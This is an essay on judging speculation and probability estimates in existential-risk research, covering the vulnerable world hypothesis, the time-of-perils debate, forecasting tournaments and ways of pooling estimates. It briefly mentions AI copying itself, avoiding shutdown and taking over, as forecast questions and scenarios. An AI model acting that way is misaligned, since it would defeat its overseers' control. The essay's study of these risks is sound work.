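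Currie later decided that this left too much unexplained. Nearly all scientific claims go somewhat beyond their evidence, so a lack of evidence doesn't set speculation apart. He now calls a claim speculative when its purpose is to advance inquiry, for example by opening a new field, suggesting an experiment or showing that something is possible. On this view, we should judge a speculation by how well it serves that purpose. A claim can therefore be speculative even when it is well supported, and it might be useful even if it is false.

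Scientists usually call a claim speculative because it has little evidence, and Currie accepts that he is recommending a new use of the word. Achinstein's definition is more useful for labelling the steps of an argument, since a reader who sees "speculation" beside a step needs to know that the evidence is missing. Currie's view is better for deciding whether a speculation is worth having. It also explains the common mistake of introducing an idea because it is interesting and then relying on it as if it were established.

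The study of existential risk probably needs more speculation than most fields. In a chapter summarised by Beard and Hobson (2024) in *An Anthology of Global Risk*, Currie argues that researchers in the field should explore many hypotheses, although scientific careers tend to reward caution. But Beard and Hobson also note that modern fears closely resemble the ancient flood story, in which human failings bring on a single disaster and a forewarned few survive in a refuge. Slow disasters that are nobody's fault make worse stories, so people may be less likely to imagine them.

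### Four tests

These accounts suggest four questions to ask about any speculation:

1. What would count against it?
2. Where could researchers look for evidence?
3. What are the alternatives?
4. What are people using it to support?

Some have suggested that a government might mistake an asteroid explosion for a nuclear attack and retaliate. Officials might instead wait for confirmation. The suggestion would be less plausible if warning systems could reliably distinguish the two events. Researchers could investigate by studying past alerts and running exercises. The suggestion is a good reason to check the warning systems, but it can't be used to estimate the total risk from asteroids.

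A speculation can fail these tests and still be true. The tests measure how useful it is and how heavily an argument can rely on it.

The fourth question is often the hardest, because people confuse three claims. "This could happen" requires only a mechanism that fits what we already know. "This is likely" requires a base rate, a model or a reasoned judgement. "We should prepare for it" depends on the probability, the harm, the resources preparation would take and how much it would achieve. A homeowner insures against a fire that will probably never happen, while an astronomer who is sure that the Sun will eventually make the Earth uninhabitable may see no reason to prepare for that this year.

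### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Bostrom thinks humanity has avoided one through luck rather than careful policy, and he points out that inventions cannot be undone.

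He illustrates this with an imagined history of nuclear weapons. A real atomic bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to make. In his version, anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments could not keep the method secret for long or remove the materials from the world, and a few people would use the weapons.

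The hypothesis itself is more exact. If technological development continues, humanity will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation "extremely likely", unless it has sufficiently left what Bostrom calls the *semi-anarchic default condition*. This condition has three features:

- States can't reliably stop individuals or small groups from committing illegal acts.
- The world has no reliable way to solve global coordination problems.
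- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

"Devastation" means the death of at least 15% of the world's population (about 1.2 billion people today), or a drop in world output of more than half that lasts over a decade. A person could therefore accept the hypothesis and still think human extinction very unlikely. Bostrom defines a separate version of the hypothesis for existential catastrophe.

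Bostrom calls the truth of the vulnerable world hypothesis an open question, though he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. He doesn't say that civilisation is doomed, since it might leave the default condition in time. A commenter on *Enlightenment Values in a Vulnerable World* says that critics often misread him on surveillance. Bostrom says only that the strength of the case for surveillance and global governance is roughly proportional to the probability of the hypothesis, and he also discusses their dangers.

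The hypothesis does badly on the first test because it has no deadline, so another safe century wouldn't refute it. Humanity's past luck is also weak evidence against it. Suppose we have drawn 1,000 balls and none was black. By the rule that Lipsitch and Inglesby applied to laboratory accidents, the chance of a black ball on each draw is then probably below 3 in 1,000. But if the chance were 3 in 1,000, another 1,000 draws would have a 95% chance of including a black ball. It would be easier to test a narrower claim, such as that by 2040 a person with basic training in biology will be able to kill millions. Researchers could check which skills and materials the task still requires.

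It does better on the second test. Ćirković argues in *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect* that the urn is a very crude picture, because new technologies grow out of existing ones rather than being drawn at random. He proposes mapping how possible technologies depend on each other, like the "tech tree" in a strategy game, and looking for dangerous branches before anyone reaches them. He answers critics who think this is too complex by pointing out that experts have often wrongly called things impossible. Orville Wright, for example, said that no aeroplane would ever fly from New York to Paris. This is a weak reply, since people remember the failed predictions of impossibility better than the correct ones, but even a partial map would be more informative than the urn.

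The main alternative is that defences will arrive in time. Bostrom allows for this by saying that a vulnerability ends when people can afford technology that prevents unacceptable damage, but he adds that there may never be such a defence against nuclear weapons. Historians could compare the two possibilities by studying how long other weapons went without an effective defence.

The battery-and-glass bomb shows that nobody can know how dangerous a discovery is before making it, but because the bomb doesn't work, it isn't evidence that the urn contains a black ball. Not knowing how dangerous a discovery will be is enough reason for modest precautions, such as Bostrom's suggestion that a few closely monitored companies should make DNA to order, so that not everyone can buy a DNA synthesis machine. Constant surveillance of the whole world would need much stronger support, because it would be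 dangerous in itself. Ćirković argues that totalitarian rule creates some of the people who would want to destroy civilisation, but he develops this from a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, so it is speculation too.

### A conjecture inside a calculation

Bostrom stated this conjecture openly, but in arguments about the very long run a conjecture can be harder to notice. Thorstad (2023), in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, examines a calculation that Bostrom published in 2013. If a billion people inhabit the Earth for another billion years, and each lives for 100 years, there will be 10¹⁶ future lives. Bostrom concluded that reducing existential risk by one-millionth of one percentage point is worth

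10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or 100 million. If the reduction applies to the risk in this century, the calculation assumes that people who escape a catastrophe now will go on to have the whole billion years.

Suppose instead that the risk stays at 1 in 6 per century, which is Ord's total for the coming century. The chance of surviving one century is 5/6, the chance of surviving two is (5/6)², and so on. With r for the risk per century, the expected number of further full centuries is

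5/6 + (5/6)² + (5/6)³ + … = (1 − r) ÷ r = 5

If a billion people are alive at a time and each lives 100 years, there are a billion lives per century. The same small reduction in this century's risk would then be worth 10⁻⁸ × 6 × 10⁹ = 60 lives, counting this century and the five expected after it. The answers differ by a factor of more than a million only because they are based on different assumptions about later risk.

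Bostrom's arithmetic is correct if he means a reduction in the total risk over a billion years. But Thorstad points out that such a reduction would be an enormous achievement, even though it sounds tiny. To have just a 1 in 100 million chance of lasting a billion years, humanity would need to keep its risk to about 2 in a million per century.

People who think that risk is high today and also expect a vast future must therefore believe that the risk will fall. The astronomer Carl Sagan called the dangerous phase a "time of perils", through which a civilisation passes if it learns to handle its own inventions. In *High risk, low reward*, Thorstad works out how far and how soon the risk must fall. He assumes a risk of 20% per century during the perilous period and a lower, constant risk afterwards. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk by a tenth, from 20% to 18%, measured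 in centuries like the present one:

| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 2 centuries | 10 centuries | 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

If the risk never fell, the value would be 0.1. The perilous period must therefore be short and the later risk very low. Thorstad compares a person who has a 20% chance of dying each day this weekend with one who has the same chance each day this year. The first has good reason to spend heavily on safety, but the second will almost certainly die anyway and might do better to enjoy the time left.

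### Reasons to expect the risk to fall

Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser. Thorstad finds this too vague and tries to make it more precise by supposing that wisdom means countries act as one. A country with 5% of the world's population would then care about 20 times as many people, so its reason to reduce existential risk would grow by a factor of 20 at most. But a reduction in risk from 20% to 0.01% is a 2,000-fold reduction. The comparison is rough, since a modest increase in effort could sometimes remove a danger completely, but nobody has explained how greater wisdom would reduce risk by that much.

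A second argument comes from economics. Leopold Aschenbrenner's model assumes that consumption increases existential risk and spending on safety reduces it. As people become richer, they gain less from extra consumption and have more to lose, so they shift resources to safety. Risk rises at first and then falls towards zero. Thorstad considers this one of the best arguments for the time of perils, but he has three objections:

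- Most people who think existential risk is high blame new technology and not consumption, and the model's results may not hold if technology is the cause.
- Safety research can create dangers of its own. A machine that pushes asteroids away from the Earth could also push them towards it.
- The model assumes that society allocates its resources in the best way. In practice each country would prefer others to pay for the world's safety.

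Other writers hope that space settlements will protect humanity, because a single disaster could no longer kill everyone. Thorstad agrees that they would help against asteroids and supervolcanoes. But Ord puts all natural risks combined at 1 in 10,000 per century, so removing them would hardly change his total of 1 in 6 for all existential risks. A colony on Mars might not be safe from a hostile AI or an engineered disease. Settlements around distant stars might be, but they probably won't exist for many thousands of years.

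Thorstad sets aside one more argument, that a powerful AI could manage all the other risks, because it raises too many questions for a single article. This omission leaves a significant gap because the argument, if correct, would explain the quick and lasting fall in risk that the other arguments don't explain. It is also speculative, because people would first have to build such an AI and survive doing so.

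His objections show that nobody has established that the risk will fall, but they don't show that it will stay at 20% in every future century, which is also an assumption.

### From "cannot be ruled out" to "at least 1%"

In an earlier version, *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), Thorstad called the time of perils hypothesis "probably false". The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell replied, in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* (2025), that this isn't enough to defeat the argument for reducing existential risk. Suppose we give a 1% probability to the most favourable case in the table and 99% to a constant risk of 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth is then worth

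0.01 × 160 + 0.99 × 0.1 ≈ 1.7 centuries

which is 17 times its value if the risk never falls. Almost all of this comes from the hypothesis that we think 99% likely to be false. To show that the expected value is low, a critic must show that the favourable case is extremely unlikely, and not just improbable.

Chappell adds that the argument fails if an equally credible possibility has equally large stakes in the opposite direction. Chappell also accepts that a person may still give a claim almost no weight, as with a stranger's promise of an astronomical reward in return for a wallet.

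In December 2025 Thorstad criticised this way of arguing as the "nontrivial probability gambit". He says its users give a claim a probability such as 1% instead of answering his objections to it, and rely on the enormous stakes to make even that probability matter.

The strongest part of Thorstad's criticism is about where the 1% comes from. A claim that nobody can rule out has a probability above zero, but that probability could be one in a billion. If nobody can rule out a million mutually incompatible futures, at most 100 of them can have a probability of 1% or more. Thorstad gives the example of a future in which everyone must listen to Christmas carols for ever. It is logically possible, but he would give it a probability below 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

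He also breaks the time of perils hypothesis into four parts. The risk must be very high now, fall within a few centuries, fall by a factor of perhaps 10,000 or more, and stay low for a million years or longer. A person who gave each part a 10% chance, given the ones before, would give the whole hypothesis a 1 in 10,000 chance. Repeated use of the gambit also lowers an argument's probability. An argument that relies on eight separate claims, each with a 1% chance given the others, has a probability of 10⁻¹⁶.

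Chappell answered that Thorstad had misread him. The 1% was only an example, and his point was that we should average over several models instead of picking the most likely one. He considers the time of perils far more credible than the carols. There is a good reason to treat them differently, because people want to avoid catastrophes and will probably keep trying, while nobody is working towards endless carols. He also denies that sceptics may treat their own starting beliefs as the default and demand arguments only from the other side.

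A commenter on Chappell's essay argued that giving a vast future a 10% chance requires believing that the risk in some distant century will be almost zero, which seemed to him just as overconfident as giving the vast future almost no chance. He withdrew the objection when he saw that the risk could fall slowly. If it is 1 in 6 this century, 1 in 7 in the next, 1 in 8 in the one after, and so on, the chance of surviving N centuries is 5 ÷ (N + 5). The sum of these chances over all future centuries is infinite, so the expected length of the future is infinite too.

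But the sum grows so slowly that over the next billion years it reaches only about 72 centuries, compared with 5 if the risk stays constant. The result becomes enormous only if later centuries are also worth more than earlier ones. If the tenth century is worth ten times as much as the present one, the hundredth a hundred times as much, and so on, the billion years are worth about 50 million present centuries. With the same growth and a constant risk of 1 in 6, they are worth only 30. Assuming a slow fall in risk therefore avoids the overconfidence, but a vast expected value then depends on a second conjecture, about how much the value of each century grows.

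Chappell is right about how to combine the possibilities, but the result depends, as Thorstad correctly says, on a probability that somebody has to defend. If the favourable case in the table has a probability of 1 in 100,000 instead of 1%, it adds only 0.0016 centuries to the value of cutting this century's risk, and the constant-risk case dominates. People who prefer 1% therefore need evidence for it. They could start by checking whether countries spend a larger share of their income on preventing catastrophes as they become richer, as Aschenbrenner's model implies.

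## Judging probabilities given by experts and forecasters

When evidence for a probability is scarce, people often rely on what experts think. A patient who hears that an operation has a 2% risk of death can ask who produced the figure, whether the hospital chose an adviser who favours surgery, what the adviser's reasons are, and how accurate such predictions have been. Readers can ask the same questions about an expert's estimate of the probability of extinction. The last is the hardest to answer because nobody has a record of predicting human extinctions, whereas a surgeon may have performed 500 similar operations.

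### The 2022 tournament

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) argues that ordinary forecasting contests work poorly for existential risk. Participants wait too long to learn whether they were right, and short-term events that can stand in for the long-term outcome are hard to find. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, tried to work around these problems. Its 169 participants, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, forecast first alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally with access to another team's reasoning.

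Forecasts about 2100 can't be scored in time to reward the forecasters, so the institute paid bonuses for writing persuasive explanations and for accurately predicting other participants' forecasts. The second method, called reciprocal scoring, had worked about as well as ordinary scoring on questions such as the effects of COVID-19 policies. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that it works where there is little evidence. They also point out that participants in any future tournament could start from the medians of this one.

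The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives the overall results, and readers discuss the figures for nuclear war in the comments. A catastrophe here means the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years.

| Outcome by 2100 | Median expert | Median superforecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
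| Extinction from AI | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | 0.55% | 0.074% |

Whether nuclear weapons or AI looks more dangerous depends on whether the question is about catastrophe or extinction. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were about twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe (4% against 2.13%), but thought AI was about five times as likely to cause extinction. These figures are medians, and forecasts varied widely within each group. A quarter of the AI experts put the chance of extinction from AI at 12% or more, and a quarter put it at 0.25% or less.

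Narayanan and Kapoor read the participants' explanations and found mostly stories about what AI might do, not calculations. For example, AI might cool the planet because computers run better in the cold, or leave for space because there are more resources there. By the definitions used here, most of this is speculation, and taking the median of many estimates based on it doesn't change that.

In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that few participants changed their minds. They find this puzzling if participants were weighing evidence impartially, but less so if participants were looking for support for what they already believed and events were unlikely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run. They also overestimated how worried everyone else was.

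### Who answered, and how the question was put

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists selection, framing and anchoring as known weaknesses of expert surveys, and there are examples of each in the tournament.

The experts were largely volunteers. An open call, *Participate in the Hybrid Forecasting-Persuasion Tournament*, asked interested people to fill in a form about their views on existential risk. About 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which tries to find the most effective ways of doing good and whose members have long worried about AI. One commenter on the results noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. He suspected that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, and so more inclined to accept arguments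 for high risk. That is a guess, but it is a good reason not to quote the 3% as what AI experts in general believe.

In a separate survey of the public, the typical estimate of extinction risk was about a million times lower when the institute asked for odds ("1 in …") instead of a percentage. The odds version came with examples of very rare events, which may have caused much of the difference. An employee of the institute thought that tournament participants would be less affected, because experts had already formed views and superforecasters are used to probabilities. A critic replied that an effect a thousand times weaker would still change the estimates a thousandfold. Nobody seems to have run the same comparison on the experts, though it would be cheap to do.

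### How the short-term forecasts turned out

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that both groups had underestimated progress in AI. This table gives the probability that each group had assigned to what actually happened:

| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| AI's score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 21.4% | 9.3% |
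| AI's score on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams | 25% | 7.2% |
| AI's score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| AI reaches gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Multiplying the four ratios between the columns gives a factor of about 65 in favour of the experts. That overstates their lead, because all four results came from the same rapid improvement in language models and are hardly separate tests. The superforecasters did better on climate technology, where both groups were too optimistic. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected $4.50 and the median expert $3.50.

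Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Both were much more accurate than a sample of educated members of the public. But individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events, which did not happen, or about quantities that change slowly. A rule that always predicts "no catastrophe" is right every time until the first catastrophe, so its success is little evidence about the risk of extinction.

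The median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation. It was no more accurate than extending the trend, though there was weak evidence that it was more accurate than predicting no change. Taking the median cancels out errors in different directions, but most participants underestimated AI progress, so it could do little to correct that error.

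The forecasters' beliefs about existential risk had almost no correlation with their accuracy. The most accurate quarter was not clearly more or less worried than the least accurate quarter, so the results give no reason to prefer 0.38% to 3%, or the reverse. The tournament therefore doesn't support the view Narayanan and Kapoor held before this study, that if anyone's numbers deserved weight it was the superforecasters'. They thought so because earlier research had found domain experts less accurate. Excellent forecasters also don't always give low figures. Samotsvety, a small team with an outstanding record, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI before 2100 at 25%, assuming no other catastrophe came first.

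Forecasters' accuracy over two or three years may also be weak evidence of their accuracy over eighty years. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study in which superforecasters could judge events 300 days away as reliably as ordinary forecasters judged events 60 days away. In 2022, the year 2100 was almost a hundred times as far away as 300 days. According to a literature review cited in *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk*, there are no good data on whether short-range skill carries over to long-range questions.

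AI forecasters have the same problem. In September 2026 an AI won the Metaculus Cup, a leading forecasting contest, for the first time. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* says that AI now equals or beats the best humans on ordinary questions, and that researchers still need to find out how far this success extends to other kinds of questions. An AI's estimate of the probability of extinction deserves the same scrutiny as a person's.

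### Twenty-two people, eight weeks

The tournament's participants may have failed to persuade each other because the format was poor. One later complained about slow feedback, hasty notes and a team of mostly anonymous usernames, and another doubted that written comment threads could handle such complex topics. In April and May 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute tried again in a study called *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, with eleven sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and eleven experts who were worried about AI. The effective altruism community and staff of Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study, recommended the experts. The groups read background material, talked on video calls and tried to work out why they disagreed.

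| Median answer | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Hours spent on the project | 80 | 31 |
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, at the start | 0.10% | 25% |
| The same, at the end | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI outperforms humans at over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| Year when AI replaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |
| Severe harm from AI within 1,000 years | 30% | 40% |

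The study's abstract gives only the final 20% and 0.12%, leaving out the fall from 25%. Even that fall is weak evidence of persuasion. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because policymakers and the public had begun to pay attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4. The 20% also doesn't measure expert opinion, since the organisers chose this group for its concern about AI risk. Nor is it directly comparable with the tournament's 3%, because "existential catastrophe" here included a collapse lasting at least a million years as well as extinction.

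The groups could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main cause of their disagreement. They also agreed that very capable AI was likely this century. This affects how to interpret the accuracy results, because someone can badly underestimate the speed of AI progress, correct the mistake, and still think extinction by 2100 very unlikely. The sceptics expected a much longer delay between capable AI and AI that dominates the world. They also thought that killing every human would remain difficult, that AI would develop dangerous goals less often, and that society would respond better.

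The disagreement reflected different reference classes. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and the concerned group from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. Both are historical inferences, and neither group could show that its cases resembled AI more closely. The concerned group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps, while the sceptics wanted to see real systems behave dangerously.

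Participants looked for *cruxes*, questions due to be resolved by 2030 whose answers would change their minds most. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find AI with dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between the two probabilities in a typical pair from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5.

Part of the reason is arithmetical. A consistent forecast already equals the average of what the forecaster might come to believe. In one of the study's illustrations, a sceptic puts the risk at 1% and gives a crux a 20% chance of happening. She would move to 3.37% if it happened and to 0.41% if it didn't:

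0.2 × 3.37% + 0.8 × 0.41% ≈ 1%

An unexpected discovery would more than triple her estimate and still leave it far below 20%.

Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing whether their own peers had changed their minds by 2030. That may be sensible, since trusted colleagues often react to real evidence. But it also means that if those peers later agree, the same evidence could be counted many times.

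### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that the median date for human-level AI in large surveys of AI researchers moved from 2061 to 2047 within a few years. Separate surveys can't show how much of such a shift comes from people changing their minds and how much from different people answering. The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which began in 2025, instead repeatedly surveys the same experts, superforecasters and members of the public over three years.

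In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), 264 experts and superforecasters again answered a question they had answered nine months earlier about AI's importance by 2040. They used a ten-level scale on which level 8 is the technology of a century, such as electricity. Their views did change, but only slightly, with the average expert moving from 7.86 to 8.06 and the average superforecaster from 7.50 to 7.89.

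The panel also forecast METR's time horizon at 80% success, the measure behind the AI 2027 model. It stood at 1.5 hours when the survey opened in April 2026, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed in May. But forecasters don't always underestimate progress. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* found that median forecasts were close to the results on four of five benchmarks and 20 percentage points too low on the fifth, a test of hacking skills.

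The panel's newest estimates of catastrophic risk are in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), from a survey in May and June. They give the median expert's probability that AI causes the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
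| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

Assuming rapid progress, the median expert put the risk from all causes by 2100 at 15%. This figure is not a probability of extinction.

To get one overall figure from the table, we would also need the probability of each scenario. If slow and rapid progress were the only possibilities, a 20% chance of rapid progress would put the risk by 2100 at 3.6%, and a 60% chance would put it at 6.8%. In 2025 the institute reported that the average expert gave rapid progress a 23% chance. But *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) pointed out that the survey had asked what share of panellists would pick each scenario. That share can differ greatly from the scenario's probability, just as someone may expect a party to win 52% of the vote and be 90% sure that it will win the election. The institute revised its report, according to the discussion below its *Introducing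 LEAP*.

### Can scoring expose an inflated risk?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we could not tell, even from a long record, whether to believe a forecaster who puts a tiny risk at 1%. Their argument is about *scoring rules*, which turn forecasts and outcomes into points. Under the logarithmic rule, the score is the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. If she gave it 99%, she loses almost nothing, and if she gave it 0%, she loses infinitely many points.

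They imagine two forecasters, F and G. F knows the true probability of every event and states it. G knows it too but never goes below 1%. The true probabilities are spread evenly from 0 to 100%, and the two answer different sets of questions. F is better, but only on the one question in a hundred where the truth is below 1%, and her average lead on those is itself only of the order of 0.01 points. Over all questions, her lead is roughly

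0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 points per question

Luck affects scores far more than this. Its effect on an average score is proportional to 1 ÷ √N, where N is the number of questions. F's lead becomes visible only when 1 ÷ √N is about 0.0001, which takes about 100 million forecasts. Under the Brier score, another common rule based on squared errors, it takes about a trillion. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that nobody can detect whether a forecaster habitually overestimates tail risks (harms with very low probabilities).

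The conclusion is too strong, because much of the 100 million comes from giving F and G different questions. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. With the other assumptions unchanged, F would have a 95% chance of finishing ahead after about 150,000 shared questions, or after 1,500 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Counting how many events happen can also reveal large exaggerations. If someone gives 1% to each of 300 independent events and her figures are right, the chance that none happens is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

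Organisers could therefore test forecasters on rare events, but these would have to be events like factory explosions or surprise resignations. A person might judge those well and still be very wrong about AI. Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar point about a forecaster who is excellent at predicting elections and then announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. The objection that skill may not transfer is harder to answer than the one about scoring.

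They also think that the infinite penalty for a wrong 0% pushes unsure forecasters towards the top of their range. Suppose a forecaster thinks the right probability is equally likely to be 1 in a million or 10%. Under the logarithmic rule, her expected score is highest if she reports the average, about 5%. But anyone who shares her beliefs should also use 5% when acting on them, so the rule does not distort her forecast. A critic should instead ask why she gives the 10% so much weight.

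### Should governments use the numbers?

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a government that restricts people's freedom, for example by stopping the open release of AI models, owes them a justification they could reasonably accept. A probability of extinction that the forecaster can't explain doesn't provide one. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk could seem to justify stopping AI development altogether, so a guess would decide a policy with major downsides. They also doubt that officials interpret such numbers correctly. Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about technology because she put the chance of AI doom at only 15%. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to extinction forecasts as research, or to companies using them.

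They want governments to choose policies that help even if the risk is negligible. They also accept forecasts of AI milestones and economic effects, because forecasters can build a relevant track record on those.

Defenders of forecasting reply that leaving out the number doesn't remove the judgement. Suppose a safety measure costs $10 billion and would cut by a tenth the risk of a catastrophe that officials value at $100 trillion. On cost alone, it is worth buying if

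probability × 0.1 × $100 trillion > $10 billion

that is, if the probability is above 1 in 1,000. An official who rejects the measure as too expensive is acting as if the risk were lower than that, whether or not she says so. If she states her figure, others can ask for her reasons. Words such as "negligible" hide the same judgement and, as the experiments on verbal probabilities showed, readers will interpret them differently.

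This reply seems right, and it supports stating a number together with its basis and range, which Narayanan and Kapoor also ask of forecasters. But it doesn't support treating a survey median as a measurement. In the example, the measure would be worth buying whether the risk was 0.38% or 3%, so officials wouldn't need to settle the dispute between the tournament's two groups. They would still need to take seriously the superforecasters who put the risk close to zero. One sceptic in the 2023 study thought a 1% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response as a 25% chance.

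Another objection, from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, is that uncertainty also weakens their claim that restricting AI development would probably *increase* existential risk. If nobody can estimate the risk well enough to justify restrictions, it is hard to see how anyone can know that restrictions would raise it. The reader agreed that policies should do some good if the risk is negligible, but wanted them to also do some good if it is high.

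People also disagree about what it means when forecasts change. Narayanan and Kapoor count it against the tournament that a repeat might give different numbers, but forecasts ought to change when new evidence arrives. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the estimated chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023 rose from 34% in mid-December 2021 to 45% in late January and 70% by 11 February, about two weeks before the invasion. During that period, troop movements and diplomacy supplied new evidence almost daily. But a change between surveys on extinction from AI might reflect new evidence or only a different group of respondents, so surveys need to record respondents' reasons along with their numbers.

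Another reader of the essay asked what forecasters assume about human action when they give a single probability of AI catastrophe. For an asteroid, we can calculate the risk if nobody intervenes and then estimate how much a deflection mission would reduce it. AI has no such baseline, because people build it, and companies work on making it controllable as part of making it useful. The panel's separate figures for slow and rapid progress partly address this. A government considering restrictions would instead need estimates of the risk with and without them.

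## Weighing and combining the different kinds of evidence

An argument about extinction may include several estimates of the same risk, such as a frequency, a model's output and a panel's median. Before combining them, it helps to check how much evidence supports each one, because the number alone doesn't show this.

Imagine two coins on a table. Nobody has ever tossed or examined one of them. Somebody has tossed the other 1,000 times and got 500 heads. Most people would put the chance of heads at 50% for either coin. The economist John Maynard Keynes (1921), in *A Treatise on Probability*, explained what differs between such cases. The probability depends on the balance between favourable and unfavourable evidence, while what he called the *weight* depends on how much relevant evidence there is altogether. A new piece of evidence can raise or lower the probability, but it always adds weight.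 (In law, as Peden (2018) warns, "weight of evidence" usually means the balance.)

If each coin now lands heads ten times in a row, Laplace's rule gives the untested coin a 92% chance (11 ÷ 12) of landing heads again and the tested coin a 50.5% chance (511 ÷ 1,012). Some philosophers call an estimate's resistance to new evidence its *resilience*. A good way to judge the weight of evidence behind an estimate is to ask how far one surprising finding would move it.

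Keynes doubted that weight mattered much in practice. He found it hard to think of a clear case in which a decision should depend on both weight and probability.

### Tracing a combined figure to its sources

Suppose a model puts the chance of some catastrophe at 0.01%. An analyst gives the model a 50% chance of being sound, and judges that the risk is 1% if it isn't. Her combined estimate has the same form as the formula for flawed arguments:

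0.5 × 0.01% + 0.5 × 1% = 0.005% + 0.5% = 0.505%

Her judgement supplies 0.5 of the 0.505, or 99%. If she publishes 0.505% as the result of her model, readers will think that the number comes from data or physics, which hardly affect it. Changing one input at a time makes this plain:

| Change | Combined risk | Share from the judgement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.505% | 99% |
| The model's figure falls to 0.001% | 0.5005% | 99.9% |
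| The fallback judgement falls to 0.5% | 0.255% | 98% |
| Trust in the model rises to 90% | 0.109% | 92% |

The judgement contributes more to the total than the model because it is the larger number. The two would contribute equally only if she were 99% sure of the model. If the model had given 1% and the judgement 0.01%, the total would be the same, but 99% of it would come from the model. An honest summary of the original case is "about 0.5%, nearly all of it from my guess of 1% in case the model is wrong", and her 50% confidence in the model is also a judgement.

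The breakdown also provides the kind of case that Keynes couldn't find. The safety measure described earlier costs $10 billion and is worth buying if the risk is above 1 in 1,000, so an official should buy it at 0.505%. But suppose a study could first establish whether the model is sound. There is an even chance that it is, in which case the risk is 0.01%, the measure is worth only $1 billion, and not buying it would save a net $9 billion. The study is therefore worth up to $4.5 billion, if waiting does no harm. If the 0.505% came from a long and stable record instead, a study would be unlikely to change it and so would be worth almost nothing. The official should therefore act differently in the two cases, even though the probability is the same.

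### Three ways to pool two opinions

At the start of the 2023 study of disagreement about AI, the median estimate was 25% in the concerned group and 0.1% among the sceptics. The simplest way to combine them is the arithmetic mean, 12.6%. The main alternative, *logarithmic pooling*, uses odds. A probability of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, and 0.1% means odds of 1 to 999. The geometric mean of the odds is

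√(1/3 × 1/999) ≈ 0.018

which is a probability of about 1.8%. Multiplying the odds without taking the square root gives 1 in about 3,000.

| Rule | Result | When it is right |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | One estimate is correct, and nobody knows which |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | Both people judge the same evidence, and each makes errors |
| Multiplied odds | 0.03% | Each person has separate evidence, and both started from even odds |

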